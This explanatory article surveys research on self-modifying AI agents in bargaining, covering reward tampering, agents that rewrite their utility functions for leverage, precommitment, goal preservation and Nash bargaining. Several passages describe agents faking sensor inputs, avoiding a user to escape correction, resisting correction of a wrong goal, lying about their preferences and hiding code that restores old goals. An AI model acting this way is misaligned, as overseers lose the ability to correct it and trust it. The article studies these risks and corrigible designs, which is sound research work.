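# Self-modifying AI agents in bargaining: reward tampering, altered preferences and precommitment

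## What it means for an AI agent to alter its own reward or preferences

A self-modifying AI agent can change its own code, weights, goals or stored preferences. Before a negotiation, it can therefore change what it is willing to settle for, which people mostly cannot do. Suppose two agents, A and B, have to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Neither has an advantage, so we would expect them to take $50 each. But A first rewrites its preferences so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80. B now has to bargain with an agent that would refuse an even split.

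Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) briefly sketched a case like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* and thought it likely that the other agent would hand over the $80. They quote an earlier version of the idea from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 imagined an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and then reveals the change to an opponent to deter an attack. Omohundro also recognized that the opponent has to believe the agent has made the change.

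In bargaining theory, the disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Here it is zero for both. A's rewrite leaves those zeros alone and changes how A ranks them, and the details of that ranking matter. Miller and colleagues give the altered agent "enormous disutility" whenever it gets less than eighty percent of the money. Taken literally, that includes getting nothing, so A would suffer as much from walking out as from accepting $50 and would have no reason to walk out. For the rewrite to bite, A has to rank a poor deal below no deal. One way to write this down is to start with an A that values only its own dollars $x$:

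$$U(x) = x, \qquad U(\text{no deal}) = 0$$

and to replace that with

$$U'(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 80 \\ -1000 & \text{if } x < 80 \end{cases} \qquad U'(\text{no deal}) = 0.$$

Any negative number would work in place of −1000. After the change, A turns down $79, even though it would previously have accepted $1 rather than get nothing.

A's baseline preferences are the ones it had before the rewrite, and they are the standard for judging whether the rewrite benefited A. If A ends up with more dollars than it would have had otherwise, it has gained, regardless of how it values the result after the rewrite. A rewrite like this one, which makes an agent demand more than it would under its baseline preferences, is called an inflated modification.

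### Reward, utility and where an agent keeps its goals

People often use "reward", "utility" and "goal" as if they were one thing. For an agent that edits itself they come apart.

Reward is the signal used to train or score a learning agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the machinery that produces it: a program that turns information about the world into a number, the sensors that feed the program, and often a channel through which users can update it. They also distinguish the reward the agent receives from the reward that would encourage the task its designers intended. The trained agent does not have to contain any of this machinery. Its policy maps observations to actions, so an engineer can delete the reward program after training without changing the policy's choices.

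A utility function, by contrast, describes an agent's choices by assigning numbers to outcomes so that $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when the agent prefers $x$ to $y$. Such a function exists, even if nobody has written it down, as long as the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never run in a circle. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recovered utility functions for 23 language models by repeatedly asking them which of two outcomes they would prefer, from a pool of 500. The answers of larger models fitted a utility function better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle. These results come from answers to a questionnaire. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their own top-rated option more than 60 percent of the time, so their stated preferences were connected to their choices,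 but only loosely.

Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a language model's own values with a reward model, the program that developers train on human ratings and use to steer the language model. The two can differ, and an agent bargains according to its own values.

The size of the numbers in a utility function means little on its own. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten doesn't change which offers it will accept. Bigger numbers make A more demanding only if they change which offers it prefers to walking out, or if somebody adds A's numbers to B's to decide who gets what.

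The preference representation is whatever part of the system stores what the agent pursues. In a trained policy, that means the weights, which encode a ranking of outcomes but not as an explicit setting such as "minimum share: 80". Mazeika and colleagues trained linear readouts on their models' internal activations, and in the larger models these readouts predicted preferences nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Changing the ranking usually takes further training.

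A language-model agent, meaning a language model inside software that lets it use tools and keep notes between sessions, has more places to store a goal, and some of them are plain text. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes five layers:

- the weights from the model's original training
- the later training that shapes its conduct
- a self-description file (some developers name it "soul.md")
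- a persistent memory
- any weight updates that the agent brings about while running

An outsider can read the file, compare it with yesterday's version and restore it. An outsider can also read the agent's memory, but it is hard to judge how that memory will influence the next decision. Changes to weights show up mainly in behaviour. Developers deliberately store goals in memory. According to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026), explicit high-level goals in memory keep an agent from drifting towards choices that only look good locally, and several agents can share these goals.

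In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model with 32 billion parameters as it worked through short lists of tasks. They found a small set of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text, whose output encodes the next task before the model starts on it. When they replaced what 250 heads read from the task description with material from a different list, partway through the original list, the model went on to write code for the other list's next task in about 94 percent of cases. They explain that the model keeps going back to the task description to work out what remains, because its architecture gives it no way to carry a goal forward over a long stretch of text. If the same holds for an agent that loads its goals from a file, then editing the file changes what the agent pursues from the next step on, without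 any change to its weights. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments concerned coding tasks that the prompt spelled out, and no agent in them edited its own goals.

An agent's memories can also affect its behaviour, so its goal file may not fully show what it will do. Tallam gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the old one. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the new trait. The score was 2.0 for an agent that had never had the edit, 7.0 with the edit and its memories in place, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift (0.68) remained. This is only a demonstration, with five test tasks and one family of models, but it suggests that B could read A's goal file, find nothing in it about $80, and still be wrong about what A will accept.

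### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Reward tampering is interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the rewarded task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a clean example. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had three "needs" (to explore, to grasp things and to open things) and earned extra reward whenever it reduced them. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with that action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents interfered with the inputs to the formula that turned needs into reward, while the formula itself stayed the same. Metoyer calculated that they would have earned the most reward by resetting once or twice and still finishing the task, but their behaviour after training stayed close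 to random.

If A can satisfy itself by pressing a button, it has no new reason to hold out for $80, so B has no new reason to offer that much.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-modification, such as an agent changing its own utility function, from wireheading, in which an agent subverts the reward or evidence that comes in from outside. In the paper's example of self-modification, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, submits a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". It then rates every position as perfect. This edit makes the chess agent trivially easy to please, whereas A's edit is a bargaining move because it makes A harder to please.

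In the 2016 model, the agent picks a pair at each step, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ is an outward action and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have next. The model assumes that the world responds only to the outward action. This is reasonable for a chess program, but it can fail in a bargain, where B is part of the world and will respond to $u_{t+1}$ if B can see it. In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, one of the results on when agents leave their reward functions alone requires the function to be private. The paper remarks that an agent whose reward function is visible might change it to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. The same reasoning suggests that an agent might change it to convince them that it will be difficult to bargain with.

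A could also lie about its preferences instead of changing them. It could tell B that it cannot accept less than $80 while still preferring $50 to nothing. A genuine modification changes what the agent will accept, while a faked one like this changes only what it says or shows. If B offers $50 and refuses to offer more, the lying agent takes the money. Miller and colleagues note that an agent would rather fake a change than make one, since a real change will sometimes make it serve its old goals badly, and that other agents can work this out and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues illustrate the limits of talk with a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows that the defender can lie, it learns nothing from the claim that the castle is strong, and it raids the surrounding fields either way. Similarly, A's claim about $80 influences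 B only as far as B believes it.

Lastly, A can keep its goal and restrict its own choices. It might hand the negotiation to a simple program that rejects every offer under $80, and give up any means of recalling it. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a response, including one that would be against one's interests when the time comes. Promises show most clearly why an agent would want this. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that offers Alice a reward for playing nice. Once she has done so, the AI only loses by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she plays mean. Both could do better if the promise were binding. Miller and colleagues propose that the AI change its utility function so that it hates breaking its word, but a device that gave Alice the reward automatically would work as well and leave the AI's goals unchanged.

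During the talks, B can hardly tell a genuine goal change from a binding commitment, because both make A refuse $79, and both can make B concede if B knows about them. If B stands firm, the bound A wishes it could override its program when the program rejects $50, while the altered A prefers to leave with nothing. The altered A may also carry its new preferences into every later negotiation, and it will not want to be changed back.

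### What B can do about it

B can precommit too, by binding itself to an ignore rule before A alters its preferences. Under this rule, B treats an altered agent as if it still had its baseline preferences, so it would offer $50 however A has changed. If A has already made the change, keeping to the rule costs B the $20 it could have had by giving in. The aim is for A to anticipate the rule and leave its preferences unchanged.

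This deterrent works only if B can tell that A's preference is new. Suppose another agent, C, has always needed $80, say because it owes a supplier that sum and anything less is useless to it. C negotiates exactly as the altered A does. A rule that penalised both would ruin a deal with an agent that had not altered itself, while penalising neither would deter nobody. A gains from the change only if B can see the new preference, but B may see it without being able to tell that it is new. For example, A's current goal file might plainly show the $80 demand but not when it was added.

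Such a change raises three questions. Would an agent that judges the future by its present goals choose to make it? If it did, would the result serve those goals better once the other side had responded? And would knowing in advance that the other side had committed to ignoring the change be enough to stop the agent?

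## When an agent would choose to alter its own goals

An agent that can rewrite its goal usually has good reason to leave it alone. Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Miller and colleagues use this example to explain why the agent will probably keep its old goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives a more drastic example, in which an agent that loves books follows an arsonist's suggestion and ends up with the goal of burning them, so it works against what it used to want.

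This argument for goal preservation applies to almost any goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), designers don't have to build the tendency in, because an agent can derive it from whatever goal it already has. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reproduced this tendency in a simulated toy universe, where an agent that made cars could take an action that produced just as many cars but also changed its reward function. The agent avoided that action whenever the new function would have led to materially different choices. The paper adds that such an agent has an incentive to block outside processes that would corrupt its reward function.

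The argument assumes that the agent has a utility function, or will give itself one. Omohundro defends this with the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others could take its money at each step. He expects a self-improving agent to remove such flaws before anybody exploits them, provided that this doesn't take too many resources. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies the step from possible exploitation to an explicit utility function as a key assumption of his theory. Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function imperfectly fitted even the largest language models they questioned, so the argument may hold only approximately for those models.

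### Omohundro's exceptions

Omohundro allowed for three situations in which an agent would change its utility function after all. They arise because the function has to be stored somewhere physical:

- The goal might refer to the stored function itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible will simply set it to zero. Omohundro doubted that anybody would want to build such an agent.
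- Storage might be expensive, so that the agent gains by deleting parts of the function it never expects to use. He considered this unlikely too.
- The agent might be in a conflict, where revealing a new desire for revenge can deter an attacker. He credits this case, the one that Miller and colleagues quote, to the researcher Carl Shulman.

Only the case of conflict bears on bargaining. Some invented numbers show how the change can serve the agent's old goal. Suppose that an attack would cost the agent 10 and that hitting back would cost it another 5. Without any desire for revenge, the agent would accept the loss of 10, and a rival that knows this will attack. With the desire, it would hit back and lose 15 in total, but a rival that believes this may stay away. If the rival stays away with probability $p$, the agent's expected loss is $15(1-p)$, compared with a certain loss of 10 if it doesn't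 change. So the change pays when

$$15(1-p) < 10, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The agent still judges the change by its present goal, as it does in the argument for goal preservation. Here it chooses to change its goal because the rival's behaviour depends on which goal the agent has.

Reward tampering need not be a further exception, because an agent that seems to drop its task for something easier may still be pursuing its original goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function amounts to "make this register as big as possible", it can increase the number without playing. If the function concerns actual games of chess, changing the register achieves nothing. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction between agents that maximise reward, which may hijack their own reward function,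 and agents whose utility function values states of the world. Miller and colleagues conclude that a robot that tampers with its register hasn't changed its goal, but its designers were wrong about what that goal was.

### Three ways to value a change

Whether an agent keeps its goal therefore depends on how it calculates the value of an action. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares three methods. The utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent picks as part of its action $a_t$ determines its next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'$ the history once the agent has acted and the world has responded. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. The value $Q$ of an action is then one of the following:

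$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\right] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q_t(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\,\right] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q_t(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same method, and $\pi$ is the agent's current policy.

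The hedonistic agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal. The agent then gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever it does in the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and might be hard for people to stop.

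The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It ignores how a rewrite would change its later behavior, so it values every possible rewrite equally. It has no reason to change its goal or preserve it, and it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this behavior from agents whose designers assumed that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

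The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its altered policy will determine its later choices. If the chess agent that can set its utility function to "return 1" were realistic, it would foresee that the change would leave it no reason to look for good moves. It would then win fewer games, which is worse by its present function, so it would leave the function alone.

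To prove this in general, suppose that some new policy would do worse than the original one, by the original utility function, after an observation the agent considers possible. For a given outward action, the choice of policy doesn't change the probability of any observation, so the new policy also does worse on average. An agent that chooses optimally won't select it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still edit itself, for instance to compute faster, as long as the edited version's actual choices are just as good by the original utility function.

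The realistic agent is still unsafe in some respects. It might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn better values by updating that function over time, it will prefer to become an agent that no longer does so.

The proof depends on the model's assumption that the world responds only to the agent's outward actions. Everitt and colleagues call this modification independence and describe it as mainly technical. In the revenge example, it means that the rival attacks just as often after the agent reveals its new preference as before. Then $p$ is zero, and the agent loses an extra 5 by adopting the desire for revenge. But if the rival stays away half the time, the realistic agent expects to lose 7.5 instead of 10, so it adopts the desire. In both cases the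 agent is maximising its original utility, and keeping its utility function is the best way to do that only while nobody else responds to the function.

### What small errors do

These results concern agents that always pick the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model and the assumption of modification independence but let the agent make small mistakes. At the outset, its choice may fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$ in expected discounted utility. They ask how much worse the agent could be doing after $t$ steps of possible self-modification, and find that the loss can reach

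$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This happens because the agent discounts the future. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ today, so an agent that tolerates errors of size $\epsilon$ today will tolerate a loss of $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. It might therefore modify itself so that it behaves well for a while and very badly later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can obtain is 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the possible loss is about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. A lower $\gamma$ makes the decline faster.

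Agents that choose perfectly but have imperfect knowledge don't have this problem. If an agent's utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, it can lose up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but this bound doesn't grow over time. The agent's goal is slightly wrong, but the agent protects it from change. Tětek and colleagues find the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor.

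Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly, but their result means an agent could drift from its baseline preferences without gaining anything. An opponent who discovers that the agent's preferences have changed therefore can't conclude from this alone that the agent changed them to get a better deal.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

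Like the hedonistic agent, a standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the reward it receives, whatever program is producing that reward at the time. Everitt and colleagues (2019) use causal influence diagrams to examine when such an agent has an incentive to tamper. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow wherever one of these can directly influence another. The agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and this would increase its reward. It can have such a goal only for things that lie on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A path alone doesn't prove that the agent has such a goal, because the influence along it may be zero.

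The paper distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that people use to train or update that program. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds the program false information about the world. For example, a self-driving car might find that a bug in its GPS receiver makes it appear to have arrived, and so stop driving.

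Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the weights to $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The agent can also flip either weight by stepping on a particular tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both weights to $+1$ and collect both diamonds and rocks.

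To remove this incentive, designers can have the agent score its plans with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. If the agent is planning at time $k$, it replaces

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\theta_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Setting both weights to $+1$ no longer makes a plan look better, because the agent doesn't use the future weights to score it.

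The future weights will still guide the agent's later actions, however, so designers have to decide whether the agent should take this into account. If it does, it is the realistic agent again and protects its current weights. In the grid world, it avoids the user so that nobody corrects it, and it gathers rocks. Designers can instead make the agent plan as if its current weights would govern everything it does later. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or flip the weights, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended. It closely resembles the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper, but its designers have made it ignorant on purpose so that people can correct it.

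Neither version stops the agent from tampering with its inputs. In another grid world, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures over a camera lens. Even with exactly the right reward function, the agent could cover its view with fake diamonds and collect the reward. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from what it sees, since an agent that has covered its view can still know that the real diamonds are elsewhere. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

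### The conditions for a deliberate change

So far the agent has had no good reason to want a different goal, except when a rival responds to it. Miller and colleagues consider this exception directly and give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
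2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues think condition 1 is probably both necessary and sufficient for an AI to choose to alter its goals. Conditions 2 and 3 describe when an AI is likely to meet condition 1. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would have little reason to change its goals, because it wouldn't need anything from the others. An AI whose goals nobody could see would have no reason to change them either, since nobody would treat it differently. The main exception is an AI that gets utility from the change itself, like Omohundro's agent that wants its stored function to have the value zero.

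Condition 3 doesn't require complete transparency. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or that a group of AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI's actions also reveal some of its preferences, and to hide them it would sometimes have to act against its own interests. In the revenge example, all of this affects $p$, because the more clearly the rival can see the desire for revenge, the more likely it is to stay away.

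An agent may also be able to get what it wants without changing its goals. If it deals with the same parties repeatedly, it might keep a promise against its immediate interest so that they trust it next time. But Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to rewrite oneself weakens this mechanism. An AI that has broken its word could regain trust by giving itself a strong dislike of lying. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and others will rely less on its reputation. They may even begin to distrust an AI that could have made itself honest and didn't.

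### Why not keep the old goal and act on the new one?

Condition 1 can seem contradictory, and Miller and colleagues discuss the problem as a riddle. Let $U$ be the agent's present utility function and $U'$ the altered one, and let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the best behaviours under $U$ and $U'$ respectively. If the change benefits the agent as judged by $U$, then $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$ under $U$, but $\pi$ was supposed to be the best behaviour under $U$. So why doesn't the agent keep $U$ and just follow $\pi'$?

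They answer that $\pi'$ can include changing $U$. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function to $U'$. Pretending won't help, because the scanner reads the function and not your behaviour. Counting the change as one of the agent's possible actions removes the contradiction, because the best plan under $U$ then begins with replacing $U$.

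The answer needs more explanation for opponents without a scanner, who can usually observe only behaviour. In the revenge example, the agent that keeps $U$ could plan to hit back if the rival attacks, and announcing this plan would be useful if the rival believed it. But the plan has the same weakness as the AI's promise to Alice. After the attack, the agent would only lose another 5 by hitting back, and a rival that knows the agent's goal can predict that the agent will back out. So the agent can't act on $\pi'$ just by deciding to, because it will no longer want to when the time comes.

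The agent could, however, bind itself to the plan in another way, such as with a device that retaliates automatically. Formally, this differs little from changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that for any policy there is a utility function that takes its highest value exactly when the agent's latest action follows the policy. An agent that can rewrite its utility function can therefore make itself follow any policy it could have bound itself to. So an agent with a binding device that others can see and trust seems to have less need to alter its goals. Altering them remains useful when no such device is available, or when the other side, like the villain with the scanner, responds to the goal itself.

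An agent also has to consider what it will do after the change. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, both adopt a utility function that gives the two products equal weight, and both expect to gain. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because, under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. The original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after approving two changes, each of which was an improvement by the standard it held at the time.

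It could have protected itself during the first change by adding a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original standard. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it, because this aversion might make it easy for the AI to drop its new concern for thumbtacks. The ally would also have worried that the AI had hidden code that would later restore its old goal. These doubts reduce what an agent can gain by changing its goals, even when its utility function is partly visible.

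### Removing one incentive and leaving the other

An agent tampers with its reward as an end in itself because the number it maximises depends on something it can change. If it scores its plans with its current reward function, it gains nothing from making that function more generous later. An agent can also alter its goal to gain leverage over others who can see the goal and will respond to it. Scoring plans with the current function does not prevent this, because the leverage brings about outcomes that the current function scores higher.

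In the causal diagrams, the 2019 paper's requirement that the reward function be private means that no arrow runs from the function to the state of the world. If another agent can read the function and adjust its behaviour accordingly, that arrow exists. A path then runs from the first agent's decision, through its future reward function and the other agent's response, to an outcome that the first agent's current function rewards. The paper also proposes an agent that treats what its user really wants as a fixed fact and learns about it from the user's feedback. The guarantee for that design likewise assumes that the feedback has no direct effect on the world, which would be false if a rival saw the feedback and responded to it.

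The design that lets users correct the agent may make it more willing to alter its goal for leverage. That agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, so in the revenge example it would expect not to hit back even if the rival attacked. It would estimate its loss after the change at $10(1-p)$ instead of $15(1-p)$, and any chance of deterring the rival would seem to justify the change. If $p$ is 0.2, the agent expects to lose 8 if it alters its goal and 10 if it doesn't, so it makes the change. But the altered agent would hit back if attacked, so the average loss is actually 12.

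## How altered preferences change a bargain

How much A gains by altering its preferences depends on how B responds. In the $100 case, an unaltered B takes the $20 that A leaves it. But B could make the same change, and Miller and colleagues point out that two agents who both insist on eighty percent would both get nothing. These are the four possible results in dollars, with A's share first:

| | B keeps its preferences | B insists on $80 |
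|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its preferences** | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
| **A insists on $80** | 80 / 20 | 0 / 0 |

A gains $30 if it alone makes the change. If B has already made it, A loses $20 by its baseline preferences when it does the same, although the altered A doesn't regret walking out.

An even split is the natural starting point partly because of what each side would lose if the talks failed. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, the side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. An unaltered A that hoped for $80 would have four times as much at stake as B and would tend to give ground, but the rewrite removes the pressure to concede.

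### The Nash bargaining solution

Not every change to A's preferences is as blunt as a refusal to take less than $80. To compare subtler changes, we need a rule that predicts a deal from the two agents' utilities. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the one that economists use most. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the agents' utilities from a deal, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ their utilities from the disagreement outcome. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains:

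$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

If both agents value only dollars and get nothing without a deal, the product is $x(100-x)$, where $x$ is A's share. It is largest at $x = 50$.

Nash derived the rule from a few assumptions about rational bargainers. They never settle for one deal when another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options are removed. He also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, so in his model B knows about any change A makes to its own preferences.

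The Nash solution can serve as a prediction of what two negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Part of the support for using it as a prediction comes from a model in which two players take turns proposing a split until one accepts, and delay leaves both worse off. As the players become more patient, the model's outcome approaches the Nash solution.

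Under this rule, A gains nothing by simply wanting the money more. Suppose A multiplies its whole utility function by a positive constant $c$. Its utility from the disagreement outcome is also multiplied by $c$, so the product becomes

$$(c\,u_A - c\,d_A)(u_B - d_B) = c\,(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

Under the Nash bargaining solution, agent A can't get a better deal by multiplying all its utilities by a positive constant. The solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains over disagreement, and the change multiplies every deal's product by the same factor. Suppose A and B are splitting 100 dollars, value money linearly and get nothing if they disagree. If A comes to value each dollar ten times as much, the solution maximizes $10x(100-x)$, where $x$ is A's share, and A still gets 50 dollars. Adding a constant to all of A's utilities, including its disagreement utility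 $d_A$, doesn't help either, because the constant cancels out of A's gain, $u_A - d_A$.

In Nash's theory, making an agent want the money ten times as much doesn't change the bargain, because the agent also has ten times as much to lose from failing to agree. The theory treats a utility function and any positive multiple of it as representing the same preferences. Rules that add up or equalize the agents' utilities don't, so multiplying an agent's utilities can change the outcome when a central system uses such a rule to allocate resources.

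### Becoming less afraid of risk

A can gain by changing the shape of its utility function. Let $x$ now be A's fraction of the money, and suppose that

$$u_A = x^a, \qquad u_B = (1-x)^b,$$

with no deal worth zero to both. The exponents describe attitudes to risk. If $a = 1$, A is risk-neutral and values an even chance of all the money exactly as much as half of it for certain. If $a = 0.5$, A is risk-averse and would swap that even chance for a guaranteed quarter. If $a$ is greater than 1, A prefers the gamble to a guaranteed half.

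The Nash solution maximizes $x^a(1-x)^b$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{b}{1-x}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A gets a third of the money against a risk-neutral B when $a = 0.5$, and half if it changes itself to $a = 1$.

The equation on the left shows why. If the two agents are about to split the $100 evenly, a risk-neutral B would accept about a 2 percent risk that the talks fail in order to hold out for one more dollar. An A with $a = 0.5$ would accept only about 1 percent, so B is more willing to hold out. When A's share has fallen to $33.33, both would accept about 1.5 percent, and neither can get the other to concede more.

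Kıbrıs gives the same numbers for a country negotiating to join the European Union, which bargains over a tariff it wants to keep high. Under the Nash rule, the tariff is one half if both sides are risk-neutral and one third if the country has a square-root utility function. The risk-averse country gets slightly more, 0.38, under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Risk aversion hurts the country under both rules.

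Greater risk aversion in one bargainer does not help the opponent in every model. Osborne (2009), in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, analyzed the moves of a particular negotiation and found that it can make the opponent worse off. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) replaced expected utility with a theory that separates people's dislike of risk from how they value money. In that theory, risk aversion affects the bargain only if the outcome itself is random. An agent deciding whether to become less risk-averse would need to know which kind of negotiation it was in.

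### Why loving risk doesn't help much

The formula $a/(a+b)$ seems to imply that A should keep going. At $a = 4$ against $b = 1$, it gives A four-fifths of the money. But Nash allowed the agents to agree on a lottery, and he noted that a fair bargain might be a chance device that decides who gains. Compare the four-fifths split with a coin toss for the whole $100:

| | A's utility, $x^4$ | B's utility, $1-x$ | Product |
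|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 80 percent for certain | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| A coin toss decides who gets everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both agents prefer the coin toss, and it is also the best outcome under Nash's rule. Every certain split other than all or nothing gives the two agents utilities that add up to less than 1, while a lottery over who takes everything gives them utilities of $p$ and $1-p$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half. A therefore gets half the money on average, the same as at $a = 1$.

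An agent that starts out risk-averse can even harm itself by changing its preferences too much. With $a = 0.5$ and no alteration, A gets a third of the money, which is worth $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ to it. If it rewrites itself to $a = 4$, it gets the coin toss instead. By its original preferences, that is worth only 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the money. If it had stopped at $a = 1$, it would have got half the money for certain, worth about 0.71.

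In the $100 case, A already values dollars linearly ($a = 1$), so it would gain nothing against a risk-neutral B by becoming bolder.

### What bargainers would claim about themselves

Economists studied a closely related problem long before self-modifying agents were a concern, in which people can't rewrite their preferences but can lie about them. In a distortion game, each agent reports a utility function, a bargaining rule picks a deal as if the reports were true, and the agents judge that deal by their true utilities.

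*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) credits the method to *Distortion of preferences, income distribution* (Kurz, 1977), which applied it to a model of taxation from *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977). In that model, citizens set taxes by majority vote. The results depend on what the other side already knows and which claims it would accept.

In the simplest case, two agents divide one good. Everybody knows that each agent wants more of it, so an agent can lie only about its attitude to risk. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this case with agents who may claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral but not risk-loving. Under the Nash rule, each agent does best to claim risk neutrality whatever the other claims, so they divide the good equally.

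Kıbrıs shows this with the tariff negotiation. If the country claims a linear utility function, the tariff is 0.5 when the Union does the same and 0.66 when the Union claims a square-root function. If the country claims a square-root function, those tariffs drop to 0.33 and 0.5, respectively. The country wants a high tariff, so the linear claim is better for it whatever the Union claims. The Union can also claim a linear function with all its numbers doubled, but this has the same effect as the ordinary linear claim.

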